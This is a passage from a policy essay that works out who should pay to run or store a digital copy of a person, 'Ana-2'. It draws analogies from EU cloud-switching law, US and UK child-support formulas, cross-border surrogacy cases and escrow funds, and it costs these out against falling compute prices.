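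Ana-2 never reaches that point. If the developer stops paying, a host usually suspends the account. An exemption copied directly from surrogacy law would let the host withdraw while she still depended on it completely. The law would have to create an equivalent of birth, a point at which the host can stop because someone else has taken over or because Ana-2 is safely in storage.

The time limits in the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, could be a starting point. Under article 25, a cloud provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move and must keep the service running meanwhile. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months. After the move, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve data. The contract must require the old provider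 to erase the customer's data after that period, but only if the switch has succeeded. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

The requirement that the switch succeed before erasure would suit Ana-2 well, because a failed transfer could otherwise destroy her. The old host should delete her data only after the new one has restarted her and she has confirmed that her memories are intact.

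The Data Act has a large gap, however, because these rights belong to the customer. The host's customer is the developer, which may not care where Ana-2 goes once it has stopped paying. A law for copies would have to let Ana-2 or her representative request the move. It would also have to make a host give notice before it stops hosting her, since the act's switching rules are for customers who want to leave.

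Requiring notice does little to protect a copy if the host has run out of money. In September 2013 Nirvanix, an American cloud-storage company, gave its customers about two weeks to remove their data, and it filed for bankruptcy on 1 October. A law requiring four months' notice would not have given Nirvanix the money for four months of electricity. Copies would need a recent backup with a second company, which would cost another $20 a month at Ana's prices.

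### When the developer stops paying for Ana-2

Suppose the developer misses a payment and does not answer the host's letters. Under the Data Act, two months' notice, 30 days for the move and 30 days for retrieval add up to about four months. The host's cost depends on how much of that time Ana-2 is running.

| What the host does for four months | Cost |
|---|---|
| Runs Ana-2 throughout | $8,000 |
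| Runs her for one month and stores her for three | $2,060 |
| Stores her throughout | $80 |

Immediate storage is cheapest, but a paused Ana-2 cannot look for another host, ask Ana for help or agree to a move. A month of running time would let her do these things. The host should therefore notify her, her representative and the public register on the day it notifies the developer. After a month it could pause her, but it would still have to transfer her without charge to any suitable host she or her representative chose. If few companies could run her, she could be stored for another six months for only $120 more.

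The developer would owe the host this money, but might never pay it. The host could protect itself by taking a $2,060 deposit before starting Ana-2, held in escrow so that the money would still be available if the host failed. For 1,024 copies, the deposit would be about $2.1 million, and a developer that could not raise this sum should not start that many minds.

If nobody has taken Ana-2 after four months, each model can govern part of the bill. The host would owe nothing towards the $1,980 for computation, like an American surrogate after the birth. It would remain responsible for the $20 of storage until somebody else registered, like an English surrogate. The host accepted custody of Ana-2 for profit, and it alone can prevent an irreversible loss, at a cost of $240 a year.

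That sum is small for one copy, but a host left with 1,024 of them would pay almost $246,000 a year, enough to ruin a small company. The host should be able to fulfill its duty by delivering the files to a public archive. The archive would have to accept them, check that they were complete and keep them from anyone who wanted to run them without permission.

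## How child-support formulas set an amount

Once a court has decided who must support a child, it usually uses a formula to set the amount. The same formulas could divide Ana-2's upkeep of $2,000 a month between Ana and the developer if both were liable for it. Suppose Ana earns $5,000 a month and the developer, a small company, earns $45,000. Ana might owe from $140 to $850 a month, depending on the formula.

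The US federal regulation *Guidelines for setting child support orders* (eCFR) requires each state to adopt one set of guidelines and presume that the resulting amount is correct. A judge who orders a different amount must explain, in writing or on the record, why the guideline amount would be unjust or inappropriate. The guidelines must also account for what the payer can afford. States have met these requirements with three main models.

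### A percentage of income

Wisconsin has the simplest model. A court takes the payer's gross monthly income and multiplies it by 17 per cent for one child, 25 for two, 29 for three, 31 for four, or 34 for five or more. The other parent's income does not affect the amount. Six states use some version of this model, according to *Guideline Models by State*, a list kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures.

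The percentages come from national studies of what share of their income parents spend on their children. According to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Child Support Standard*, they rest on the principle that a child's standard of living should, as far as possible, not suffer because the parents live apart. The standard assumes that the parent who lives with the child already shares income directly with the child.

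At 17 per cent of her income, Ana would owe $850 a month whatever Ana-2 costs, so if the host's price rose tenfold, her payment would cover only a small part of the bill. The same percentage of the developer's income would add $7,650, and together they would pay more than four times Ana-2's upkeep. A percentage works fairly well for children because richer parents spend more on them, but the host charges the same for Ana-2 no matter who ordered her.

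Britain also charges a percentage, with lower rates and more steps. Child Maintenance Service's *How we work out child maintenance* sets out the calculation. The service takes the paying parent's gross income from tax records, subtracts pension contributions and converts the result to a weekly figure. It reduces that figure by 11, 14 or 16 per cent if the parent or their partner gets Child Benefit, a state payment, for one, two, or three or more other children. Then it applies these rates:

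| Children to be supported | Weekly income up to £800 | Weekly income from £800 to £3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12% | 9% |
| Two | 16% | 12% |
| Three or more | 19% | 15% |

A parent with one child and an income of £1,000 a week would pay £96 on the first £800 and £18 on the rest, less a deduction if the child regularly stays overnight. Parents on very low incomes or certain benefits usually pay £7 a week in total. The service ignores income above £3,000 a week, although the other parent can ask a court for more.

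### Income shares

Most American states count both parents' incomes. The idea, as NCSL puts it, is that a child should receive the same proportion of parental income as if the parents lived together. The Kansas Supreme Court's *Kansas Child Support Guidelines* (2025) are a typical example:

1. The court works out each parent's monthly income and subtracts any support the parent is already paying under other orders.
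2. It adds the two incomes together and calculates each parent's share of the total.
3. It looks up the child in a schedule, which gives an amount for each combined income, number of children and age group.
4. It divides that amount between the parents in proportion to their incomes, and does the same with health insurance and childcare.
5. The parent who lives with the child keeps their own share to spend on the child, and the other parent pays theirs.

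Suppose a four-year-old's parents earn $6,000 and $4,000. The schedule gives $1,371 for a child under six at a combined income of $10,000. If the child lives with the lower earner, the higher earner pays 60 per cent of that amount, or about $823, plus the same share of any insurance and childcare costs.

For Ana-2, the host's invoice could replace the schedule. Ana earns a tenth of the combined $50,000, so she would pay $200 and the developer $1,800. If the host cut its price, both would pay less. This suits Ana-2 better than a percentage of income because her upkeep has a known price, while the cost of raising a child has to be estimated.

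But replacing the schedule with an invoice changes the model. Kansas bases its schedule on what families at each income spend, so a child with richer parents gets more. An invoice covers only what Ana-2 needs to keep running, however much the developer earns.

### A reserve for the payer

Delaware first sets aside the income each parent needs to live on. A Delaware family court judge developed this method, called the Melson formula. In 2018, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted only three states that used it: Delaware, Hawaii and Montana.

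The Delaware Courts' *2026 Delaware Child Support Formula* (2026), the current version, is a two-column form. Suppose one parent earns $4,600 a month and owes support for one child, who lives with the other parent. The other parent earns $2,600 a month, and neither parent has any deductions or other dependants.

- Each parent keeps a self-support allowance of $1,600. That leaves $3,000 and $1,000, so the paying parent has 75 per cent of the money available.
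- The child's basic needs count as $800, made up of $420 per child and $380 for the household. The paying parent owes 75 per cent of this, or $600.
- The paying parent now has $2,400 left and owes 12 per cent of it, or $288, so that the child shares in the parent's standard of living.

The total is $888. The form also limits the payment to half of the parent's available income. Half is $1,500 here, so the limit doesn't reduce the payment.

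If Ana had a reserve of $1,500, she would have $3,500 available against the developer's $45,000, and her share of the upkeep would fall to 7.2 per cent, or about $144. With Delaware's actual allowance of $1,600, she would pay about $140. The developer gets no reserve here because a company has no rent or groceries to pay for, and it should already have deducted its business expenses from its income.

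| Rule | Ana pays | The developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 17% of income | $850 | $7,650 |
| Income shares | $200 | $1,800 |
| Income shares, with a $1,500 reserve for Ana | $144 | $1,856 |

All of these figures apply only if Ana is liable. A formula that splits the cost according to income doesn't factor in who chose to make the copy, so a court would have to settle that before using the formula.

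The federal rule requires every state to protect poor payers with a self-support reserve or another adjustment. OCSE, the federal child-support office, let the states choose the method. Hodges and Vogel, whose research the Institute for Research on Poverty summarises, calculated what several kinds of low-income parent would owe in every state. Some states put the paying parent's basic needs first, others put the child's first, and many fall in between. Kansas subtracts the federal poverty guideline for one person from the payer's income. If the remainder won't cover the usual amount, the judge sets a payment in the child's best interests.

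Letting Ana keep a reserve doesn't reduce the money for Ana-2's upkeep as long as the developer can make up the difference. If it can't, the host gets a dollar less for every dollar Ana keeps. A legislature might still prefer to protect Ana, because the host can run Ana-2 more slowly when money is short, while Ana's need for food can't be put off in the same way.

### What a company can afford

Child-support formulas start from a person's income, which is harder to define for a developer. A young technology company may lose money for years while it spends heavily on staff and computers. If a court looked only at profit, the company would owe nothing for Ana-2, and Ana would have to pay the whole $2,000.

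Family courts deal with a smaller version of this problem when a parent owns a business. Wisconsin counts a company's undistributed income as the parent's own if the parent controls the company or can access its earnings. It also adds back the depreciation the company claimed for tax and subtracts a smaller allowance, so that generous tax rules don't make the parent's income look too low. Kansas lets a judge assume an income for a parent who is deliberately out of work, after considering that parent's assets, skills and work history.

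A court could treat a developer the same way, looking at its cash, the money it has raised and its spending on computing. A company that spends $500,000 a month on computing would struggle to argue that it cannot afford $1,800 for Ana-2.

A developer might also refuse to disclose its finances. In Britain, the Child Maintenance Service can then estimate a parent's income from earlier records or official earnings statistics, or charge a default rate, which is £39 a week for one child. A parent at the £3,000 limit would normally owe £294 for one child, so a rich parent on the default rate pays much less than they owe until the service finds out the true figure and collects the difference. A late payment would help Ana-2 much less if the host had already paused her. A developer that withholds its accounts should therefore owe her whole upkeep by default, and could reduce that amount by producing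 them.

### Payers with several families

A payer may have children in more than one household, much as Ana could have copies run by different hosts. In *Rupp v. Grubb* (1998), Tom Grubb owed support for two children by different mothers when a court sentenced him to 188 months in prison for drug crimes. A district judge reduced both orders to match his prison income. The Kansas Supreme Court reversed, holding that imprisonment alone could not justify lowering support. It did not decide how to divide a payer's money between families.

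The federal rule has since superseded the case, and states may no longer treat imprisonment as voluntary unemployment when they set or change an order. According to *Kansas Child Support 2020*, the federal agency reasoned that treating it that way in effect stopped prisoners from asking for a reduction, although federal law entitles parents to ask for one when their circumstances change. Kansas now follows the federal rule, though its judges may still consider the circumstances of the imprisonment.

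*Rupp* might appeal to someone drafting a law for copies, because a developer could lose its income through its own crimes, such as illegal copying, and keeping the order at $1,800 would stop it from benefiting from them. But a company with no income can't pay $1,800, and Ana-2 needs someone who can. A court could lower the developer's monthly payment and record the rest as a debt.

States divide a payer's money between families in several ways. Wisconsin deducts the older obligation from the parent's income first. *Your guide to setting support amounts* (2020), from the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families, gives the example of a parent who earns $2,500 a month and already pays $625 for two children. The court charges 17 per cent of the remaining $1,875, so a younger child in another family gets $318.75 a month.

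This method works for two or three families. If each of Ana's copies counted as a new family, the first would get $850 a month, the second $705.50 and the twenty-fifth less than $10, leaving Ana $47 a month to live on. Ranking copies by age also doesn't make sense if a developer started them all within the same minute.

Delaware's formula follows a fairer principle. Justia's *Smith v. Francisco* lists the number of people who depend on the payer among the formula's factors, and the aim is to divide the money among them "as equally as possible" according to their needs. The formula therefore counts only 70 per cent of the available income of a parent who supports other children. If the children live in three or more households, it also lowers the limit on each payment from 50 to 35 per cent.

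### A thousand copies

No formula was designed for a payer with a thousand dependants. Wisconsin's percentages stop rising at five children, so Ana would never owe more than 34 per cent of her income, or $1,700 a month. Divided equally among a thousand copies, that is $1.70 each, less than a tenth of the cost of just storing one. Britain's rates stop rising at three children. A parent at the income limit would owe at most £482 a week, or 48 pence per copy.

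Formulas based on cost fail in the opposite way. A thousand copies would cost $2 million a month. Under an income-shares formula, Ana would owe $200,000 and the developer $1.8 million, each 40 times their income. Kansas has a special rule for parents with more than six children, but it would not solve this problem, because it requires the court to consider the children's established needs and award more than the schedule gives for six.

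Together Ana and the developer earn enough to run 25 copies. They could instead store all thousand for $20,000 a month, which would leave $30,000. If they also spent the $30,000 on running them, each copy could run at full speed for about 11 hours a month.

A guideline for copies could therefore pay for every copy's storage first and then divide the running time equally, so that no copy would be deleted to keep another running. The copies would still have a meagre life, and supporting them would take every dollar that Ana and the developer earn. If some income were reserved for Ana, the copies would get less. No method of division can close the gap between the $50,000 available and the $2 million needed, so the only real protection is to stop a developer from making more copies than it can afford.

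### What to measure

A guideline for copies would need to set a standard of living, and the most important part of that standard would be how fast the copy runs. If subjective time depends on computing speed, as Bostrom and Shulman think, each month of Ana-2's experience costs $1,980 in computation, whether she lives it in two weeks or two months. Storage costs $20 per calendar month, however much of the month she experiences.

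Ordinary human speed would be a sensible default, because it lets Ana-2 talk to her friends without either side waiting. If the payers could pay only $1,000 a month, the host could run her at just under half speed. She would lose less if she could instead choose to run at full speed for half of each month. An AI system has no natural speed, so a guideline might use its normal working speed.

Memory costs include working memory to run a mind and storage for everything it has learned. As Ana-2 gets older, her saved state may grow. Kansas already adjusts child support for age, giving a child under six 84 per cent of what a teenager gets. A guideline for copies could instead use the size of the saved state, which a host can measure exactly.

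The host's invoice is a convenient measure of upkeep costs, but a host could inflate it, especially if Ana-2 couldn't move to another host. Kansas allows childcare costs only if they are "actual, reasonable, and necessary", and lets the judge decide whether they are. A court could similarly judge whether Ana-2's invoice is reasonable by comparing it with other hosts' prices.

Prices would also need frequent updating. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *State of Delaware*, Delaware revises the dollar amounts in its formula every two years and reviews the whole formula every four. Computing prices can change a lot in two years, so a developer on a fixed schedule might soon pay several times the real cost.

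### Should a copy share in a payer's wealth?

In Delaware, a child of rich parents is entitled to support beyond its basic needs. If Ana-2 had the same right, the developer would owe her 12 per cent of what it had left after paying for her upkeep, or nearly $5,200 a month before Delaware's reduction for high incomes. Ana would owe about $390 on top of her $140.

The usual argument for this is that the child would have shared the parents' standard of living if the family had lived together. That doesn't apply to the developer, which has no household Ana-2 could have lived in. Her claim against Ana is stronger, since she remembers living in Ana's home and spending Ana's salary, and being copied has made her poorer. But that is a claim to part of what Ana owned when the host started Ana-2. It doesn't explain why she should get a percentage of whatever Ana earns for years afterwards.

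Sharing wealth would also have bad effects. Anyone who wanted to live off a rich person's income could try to become that person's copy, or make one and control it. The developer could not predict its costs, because a good year would raise what it owed to every copy it had ever ordered.

A fixed standard would avoid both problems. Ana-2 would get ordinary speed, enough memory to keep learning and a tolerable environment, whether a billionaire or a small company had ordered her. The standard should be generous enough for a decent life, because someone who lives entirely on a computer can be kept running in misery for very little money. If Ana-2 wanted more, she could pay for it from her own earnings or hold the developer to anything extra it had promised.

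### What running a copy costs

No real price exists yet for running a human emulation. The price would depend heavily on how much detail the emulation needed. A model that only tracked when neurons fired would need far less computing power than one that also simulated the chemistry inside them.

Bostrom and Shulman judge that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, came close to the computational scale of a mouse brain. A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, which suggests that emulating one would take much more hardware than running GPT-3 did. This rough comparison doesn't give a dollar figure, though, and an emulation might need far more computation per neuron than a language model does.

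The price of an AI system rarely shows what one copy costs to run. Companies usually charge customers for the amount of text a model reads and writes, so an agent that works all day costs much more than one that mostly waits. Many copies can also share the same machines. The model's weights, which take up most of the memory, are identical in every copy, so a computer can load them once and use them for many conversations. If machines costing $1,500 a month could serve ten copies, each copy's share would be $150.

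Families with several children spend less on each one, because the children share bedrooms and hand down clothes. Kansas assumes this saving in its formula, and Wisconsin charges 17 per cent of the paying parent's income for one child but 25 per cent, not 34, for two. A guideline should likewise charge a developer for the combined cost of its AI copies. Copies of a human emulation would probably save less by sharing, because each one's brain would change as it learned and they would soon have less in common.

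### Bostrom and Shulman's 0.1 per cent

Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, in case people want to revive them and give them better lives. They suggest it may be reasonable to spend "on the order of 0.1%" of a system's running budget on storing it. They add that the records would also be useful to historians and safety researchers.

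For Ana-2, 0.1 per cent of the budget would be $2 a month, a tenth of what her storage costs. If the developer saved this money while she was running, ten years of contributions would pay for one year of storage, far short of the lump sum needed to keep her indefinitely. The contributions may cover more of the storage cost for AI systems, because a company can store one set of weights for all the copies and only a small file of memories for each.

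Bostrom and Shulman would ideally save the full state of every instance at every step, but they think this would probably cost far too much. They would prefer at least to save the full state when a run ends. If even that is too expensive, they would keep the original model and everything that went into the run, such as random numbers and users' keystrokes, so that somebody could recreate the final state exactly. Keeping only the model and these inputs is a good way to save money on an AI system that answered questions for ten minutes.

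Recreating Ana-2 after five years would be a bad way to preserve her, because it would mean repeating all five years of computation. That would cost $118,800, enough to store her for 495 years. Bostrom and Shulman also believe that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. If they are right, Ana-2 would have to live through those five years again, including anything she would much rather forget.

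## Surrogacy children stranded abroad and money set aside in advance

A child-support formula is useful only if a court can enforce it against the people who owe the money. Ana may live in one country, the developer in another and the host in a third, and the three countries' laws may differ on who must pay for Ana-2's upkeep. In international surrogacy, conflicts between two countries' laws have already left some newborns stranded for months.

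### Baby Manji

In November 2007 a Japanese couple, Ikufumi and Yuki Yamada, arranged a surrogacy through a clinic in Anand, in the Indian state of Gujarat. As Kari Points recounts in *Commercial Surrogacy and Fertility Tourism in India*, the clinic made an embryo from Ikufumi Yamada's sperm and an anonymous donor's egg. The couple divorced in June 2008, and the surrogate, Pritiben Mehta, gave birth to a girl, Manji, on 25 July. Yuki Yamada wanted nothing to do with the baby. The donor's role had ended when she gave the egg and the surrogate's when she gave birth, so none of Manji's three possible mothers was legally responsible for her.

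Ikufumi Yamada did want her, and the contract made him responsible if the couple separated. But he couldn't get her out of India. The Japanese embassy refused her a passport because Japanese law treats the woman who gives birth as the mother, and that woman was Indian. For a time it looked as though he would have to adopt his own daughter, which an Indian law of 1890 did not allow a single man to do. An Indian passport required a birth certificate with a mother's name on it, and the registrar did not know which of the three women to name.

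Yamada went home when his visa ran out. After bombs killed 49 people in Ahmedabad, where Manji was born, a family friend had her moved to a hospital in Jaipur. The friend's wife breastfed her, and Yamada's mother, who was in her seventies, came from Japan to look after her. On 8 August the municipality issued a birth certificate that named only the father. A child-welfare group then accused the clinic of trafficking and asked the Rajasthan High Court for custody.

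The Supreme Court of India ended that case on 29 September without deciding who Manji's parents were. Justice Pasayat, in *Baby Manji Yamada Versus Union of India & Anr*, referred any complaints to a child-rights commission and recorded the government's undertaking to decide on her travel papers within four weeks of a proper application. The passport office issued a certificate that listed no mother or nationality and was valid only for Japan. Japan granted a one-year humanitarian visa, and three-month-old Manji flew to Osaka with her grandmother.

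Manji's father, a surgeon, was willing to support her from the start, so she needed a document rather than money. The certificate let her travel while her parentage was still unresolved. A court could likewise let a willing host abroad receive Ana-2's data before anyone has settled who must pay for her upkeep.

### Twins with no parents in law

An English couple had a similar experience in Ukraine. They hired a married Ukrainian woman, who gave birth to twins conceived from the English husband's sperm and donor eggs. In *Re X & Y* (2008), Mr Justice Hedley found that the two countries' laws contradicted each other on who the twins' parents were. Under Ukrainian law, the English couple were the parents, and the surrogate and her husband had no obligations once she had handed over the twins. Under English law, the surrogate was the mother, and her husband was the father because he had consented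 to the arrangement.

The twins therefore had no nationality. Ukraine owed them nothing except a place in a state orphanage, "as an act of basic humanity". The couple could not pass British nationality to children who were not legally theirs, had no right to bring them to Britain and could not stay in Ukraine after their own visas expired. Hedley described the twins as "marooned stateless and parentless". Immigration officials eventually used their discretion to admit the twins, after DNA tests showed that the husband was the biological father.

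The couple then applied for a parental order, but they had paid the surrogate more than her reasonable expenses, giving her €235 a month during the pregnancy and €25,000 after the birth. Hedley authorised the payments and made the order, but he found this "most uncomfortable". Parliament had decided against commercial surrogacy, yet by the time a case reached court, refusing an order would nearly always harm the child. He thought that upholding the policy would require enforcing it much earlier.

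A judge would face the same difficulty if a developer had started Ana-2 without providing for her upkeep, because cancelling the arrangement would punish Ana-2 rather than the developer. That is another reason to check the developer's funds before the host starts her.

### Babies in a Kyiv hotel

In March 2020 Ukraine barred foreigners from entering because of the coronavirus. By mid-May, 51 babies born to surrogates were lying in rows of cots in a small hotel on the edge of Kyiv, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian surrogate babies bound for U.S., Europe stranded by virus lockdown* (2020). The hotel belonged to BioTexCom, a surrogacy clinic. Varenikova, in *Mothers, Babies Stranded in Ukraine Surrogacy Industry*, put the number at 79 at one point. Nationwide, the authorities counted at least 100 stranded babies and thought up to 1,000 might be born before the ban ended, according to a news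 report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

Global News (2020) reported that the parents of sixteen of the babies had managed to reach Ukraine. Gulf Times' *Ukraine's surrogate babies stranded by lockdown* described a Spanish father, Rafa Aires, who had arrived before the ban but could not take his daughter home because there were almost no flights and he had not finished the paperwork. Nannies employed at the hotel fed the other babies. Grytsenko (2020), in *The stranded babies of Kyiv and the women who give birth*, saw them cradling some babies while others cried in their cots.

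The clinic had a commercial reason to look after the babies, since its customers still wanted them and were only late. A host would have a similar reason to keep Ana-2 running if a bank error had delayed the developer's payment, but not if the developer had gone bankrupt.

### When the responsible people are abroad

In *Re X & Y*, each country's law named a couple in the other country as the parents. Manji's case was similar, because Japanese law named the Indian surrogate while Indian officials looked to a father in Japan. In Kyiv, Ukrainian law already made the foreign customers the parents, so the immediate problem was the border. In each case, the people whom local law held responsible could not simply come and take the child home.

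All these children had at least one adult who wanted them, so no court had to order anyone to pay. But on 29 April 2026 a court in Alicante ordered a Mexican surrogate to pay €150 a month for a two-year-old boy who lives in Spain with his father, according to À Punt's *Una gestant subrogada de Mèxic, obligada a pagar 150 euros de pensió* (2026). The judge called her the "non-custodial" mother, suspended her parental authority so that only the father can exercise it, and gave her no right to visit or contact the boy. Los Andes' *Polémico fallo en España* reports that she also owes half of certain extraordinary expenses, although the judgment recognises no biological link between her and the boy. Nobody appealed, so the order is final.

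The order fits Spain's wider refusal to accept foreign surrogacy arrangements. The Spanish Supreme Court had declined to recognise an American judgment in favour of the intended parents because it considered surrogacy contracts contrary to public policy (EAPIL, *The Spanish Supreme Court on Surrogacy Contract and Public Policy*, 2025). Intended parents must now rely on biological fatherhood, adoption or foster care, according to EAPIL's *New Rules on the Registration in Spain of Births by Surrogacy* (2025). Under these rules, the father can become a legal parent while the surrogate remains the legal mother.

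The surrogate in Alicante was liable for a parent's costs but had almost none of a parent's rights. Hosts could face the same risk. A host might owe nothing for Ana-2 under its own country's law, but a court in the developer's country could still order it to pay. The host could ignore that order only if it had no money or customers there.

### The Hague parentage project

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), which drafts treaties on cross-border legal disputes, began work on these conflicts in 2010. HCCH's *Final Report on the Feasibility of a possible Convention* (2025) uses the term "limping legal parentage" for parental status that is recognised in one country but not in another. A working group with delegates from 25 members drafted a treaty under which countries would recognise each other's court judgments on parentage.

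The draft would have done little for Manji or the twins, because it did not cover parentage that arises automatically or appears only on a birth certificate. Neither family had a judgment when their problems began. The Spanish case involved a judgment, but the draft let a country refuse to recognise any judgment that followed a surrogacy arrangement.

The delegates could not agree on safeguards. Some wanted countries to recognise a judgment only if the surrogate had been old enough, consented freely and not been trafficked. Others replied that refusing recognition would penalise children for what adults did before they were born. One delegation objected to any mention of surrogacy in the text. In March 2026 the organisation's governing council decided not to take the project to the next stage, according to HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026). It asked its staff to monitor developments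 and report before its 2028 meeting, so the project could resume.

The draft also excluded the duties that follow from parentage, such as child support. Another Hague treaty, the 2007 Child Support Convention, already helps people collect support across borders. Governments have evidently found this easier to agree on than who is a parent. By November 2023, 48 countries and the European Union had joined the convention, according to an update on the legal blog Conflict of Laws.

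A treaty on digital copies could likewise require countries to enforce each other's upkeep orders without classifying Ana-2 as a person, a child or a piece of software.

### A copy with links to three countries

Suppose the developer is in country A, Ana lives in country B and the host runs Ana-2 in country C. The countries' laws might be as follows.

| Country | Who is there | Local rule | Who pays under that rule |
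|---|---|---|---|
| A | The developer | Whoever runs a copy pays for it | The host |
| B | Ana | An original who did not order the copy owes nothing | Not Ana |
| C | The host | Whoever orders a copy pays for it | The developer |

Neither the developer nor the host is liable in its own country. Someone acting for Ana-2 could win a judgment against the developer in C, but would then need A to enforce it, and A might refuse, as Spain did. If A and C swapped rules, both companies would be liable at home. Although each rule is reasonable by itself, Ana-2's support would depend entirely on which company was in which country.

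Country C is in the best position to prevent this, because the machines are there. It could forbid the host to start Ana-2 until the developer has deposited a financial guarantee that C's courts can reach. The developer might then choose a host in a country with no such rule. That is much easier than moving a pregnancy, because the developer can send Ana-2's data abroad in minutes. Country A should therefore require the same guarantee from its own companies wherever their copies run.

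Unlike the twins, Ana-2 needs no visa, but the law can still block a transfer. A court in A might treat Ana-2 as the developer's property and order the host not to release it, or C might restrict exports of personal data. The guarantee should pay whichever approved host is running or storing Ana-2, so that payments continue if Ana-2 moves to another country.

### Someone answerable on the spot

After Manji's case, India considered a rule that did not depend on foreign courts. A draft law published in 2010 would have required foreigners who wanted a surrogate in India to appoint a local guardian. If they failed to collect the child, the guardian would have had to take the child in and be responsible for the child's well-being, and could have handed the child to an adoption agency after a month. The draft never became law. India stopped accepting foreign clients for surrogacy in 2015 and has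 allowed only unpaid surrogacy since 2021.

A local guardian would have helped in Kyiv, where the parents could not enter the country. A developer could likewise appoint a company in the host's country to be responsible for Ana-2. But the developer would be tempted to appoint the cheapest company, perhaps one with an office but no assets, so the local company would need to control enough money to pay for Ana-2's upkeep itself.

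The developer could provide that money in several forms:

- **Escrow.** The developer gives cash to an independent company, which pays the host's invoices. The money is there from the start, but the developer cannot use it for anything else.
- **A surety bond.** A bonding company promises to pay if the developer does not, in return for a fee, and can then recover the money from the developer. This ties up less cash. Because the bonding company might decline to renew, the law should make it pay the full sum into escrow if the developer cannot find a replacement.
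- **Insurance.** Many developers pay premiums, and the insurer covers the copies of those that fail. This works well if failures are occasional. If a slump bankrupted half the industry in one year, the insurer might fail too.

Whether the developer's other creditors could seize the money is a question for bankruptcy law.

### The missing escrow money in Houston

Surrogacy clients often use escrow so that a surrogate can rely on being paid throughout her pregnancy. California requires agencies that are not run by lawyers to send their clients' money to a licensed and bonded escrow company or a lawyer's trust account. The collapse of a Texas company shows why it matters who holds the money.

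Surrogacy Escrow Account Management, or SEAM, held intended parents' money and paid their surrogates' fees and medical expenses until mid-June 2024, when payments suddenly stopped. Christena Doan, a surrogate in Indiana, was 12 weeks pregnant when she received an email saying that all accounts were frozen, according to KPRC 2's *Payments abruptly stop for 12-weeks pregnant surrogate in alleged escrow scheme* (2024). *From hope to heartbreak* (Coburn, Lorenzo and colleagues, 2024) describes a Georgia couple who had deposited tens of thousands of dollars and were planning a party for their unborn daughter.

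A lawsuit accused SEAM and its owner, Dominique Side, of misappropriating more than $10 million. It alleged that Side had spent clients' money on a music career, property and a clothing line, and it listed losses of $10,000 to $109,000 for 35 families, according to Axios' *FBI probing Houston surrogacy escrow company* (2024). NBC DFW's *Surrogacy escrow company owner accused of defrauding clients to fund rap career* put the alleged total at more than $16 million. The FBI opened an investigation, and a judge froze the company's assets within two weeks of the first reports, according to the timeline in FOX 26 Houston's *Houston surrogacy company scandal*.

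Families have recovered little of the alleged total so far. In 2025 a Texas judge ordered Side and SEAM to pay more than $1 million to families who had sued, and Washington state obtained a restitution order, KPRC 2 reported in *Houston surrogacy escrow company ordered to pay restitution after Washington state investigation*. At that time no court had held Side criminally responsible. A trust now owns five acres that once belonged to the company and may eventually use the land to repay families, KPRC 2 found.

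Escrow protects a surrogate if her clients run out of money or change their minds, but it doesn't protect her from the escrow company. If a similar company held Ana-2's money and stole it, she might not find out until the host paused her. A bank should therefore hold her fund in a separate account that can pay only approved hosts, and a regulator should check the balance every month. The bank should also carry insurance against theft by its own staff.

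These precautions matter more for a copy than for a pregnancy, because a surrogacy account usually has to last a year or two, while Ana-2's fund might have to last through several generations of managers.

### How much to set aside

Ana-2's upkeep is $24,000 a year. Suppose the fund pays this at the start of each year and earns 3 per cent a year after inflation on the rest. The first payment requires $24,000 today. The second requires only about $23,300 today, because that money earns interest for a year first. If the host's price also falls each year, later payments require still less.

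Each payment therefore costs a fixed fraction of the one before it, measured in today's money. Adding up the payments gives this formula:

Fund = C × (1 − vⁿ) ÷ (1 − v), where v = (1 − d) ÷ (1 + r)

C is the first year's upkeep, n is the number of years, r is the interest rate and d is the yearly fall in price. If the fund has to last forever, vⁿ approaches zero and the formula simplifies to C × (1 + r) ÷ (r + d).

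| What the fund pays for | Yearly fall in price | Fund needed |
|---|---|---|
| Running Ana-2 for 18 years | None | $340,000 |
| Running Ana-2 for ever | None | $824,000 |
| Running Ana-2 for 18 years | 20% | $106,000 |
| Running Ana-2 for ever | 20% | $107,000 |
| Storing Ana-2 for ever | None | $8,240 |

If prices stay the same, supporting Ana-2 for ever costs well over twice as much as supporting her for the length of a childhood. If prices fall by 20 per cent a year, supporting her for ever costs only about $1,000 more, because her annual upkeep has fallen to about $430 by the nineteenth year. A developer that expects such a fall has little to gain by arguing about when its duty should end.

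Storage is cheap enough for a legislature to require developers to set aside the full amount in cash. The small developer that earns $45,000 a month could cover the $8,240 for storage from a week's income, but the $824,000 for running the copy would take all its income for 18 months. A sensible minimum would be to require the storage money in escrow and allow a bond or insurance for the running cost. Permanent storage for 1,024 copies would still cost about $8.4 million.

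### How fast the price might fall

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, a fund of $26,000 would keep Ana-2 running forever, since her second year would cost less than $2,000 and her costs would keep falling.

But the estimate compares whichever models reach the score most cheaply at each date. Much of the saving comes from replacing an older model with a newer one that needs less computation for the same score. A customer who wants correct answers can switch models, but replacing Ana-2 with a cheaper mind that passes the same tests would end Ana-2. If the developer set aside only $26,000 and the price actually fell by 20 per cent, the money would run out about five weeks into the second year.

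Hardware prices are a better guide, because new chips can run the same mind. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years, so the price of a given speed fell by about 24 per cent a year. Better software could save more if it performed exactly the same computation with less work. Compressing Ana-2 to fit a smaller machine would be riskier, because it might change how she thinks.

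An assumption of 20 per cent is therefore reasonable for chips but may be optimistic for the whole invoice. The host also pays for electricity, buildings and staff, whose prices do not follow the price of chips. A mind also needs a lot of memory, which has improved more slowly than processing speed. Shortages can push prices up for a year or two, and a fund that has to pay extra early on loses the interest that money would have earned.

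The price could also stop falling. If it fell by 20 per cent a year for ten years and then stayed level, Ana-2 would need about $165,000 to run forever, more than 50 per cent above the $107,000 in the table. The developer might no longer exist by the time anyone noticed the shortfall.

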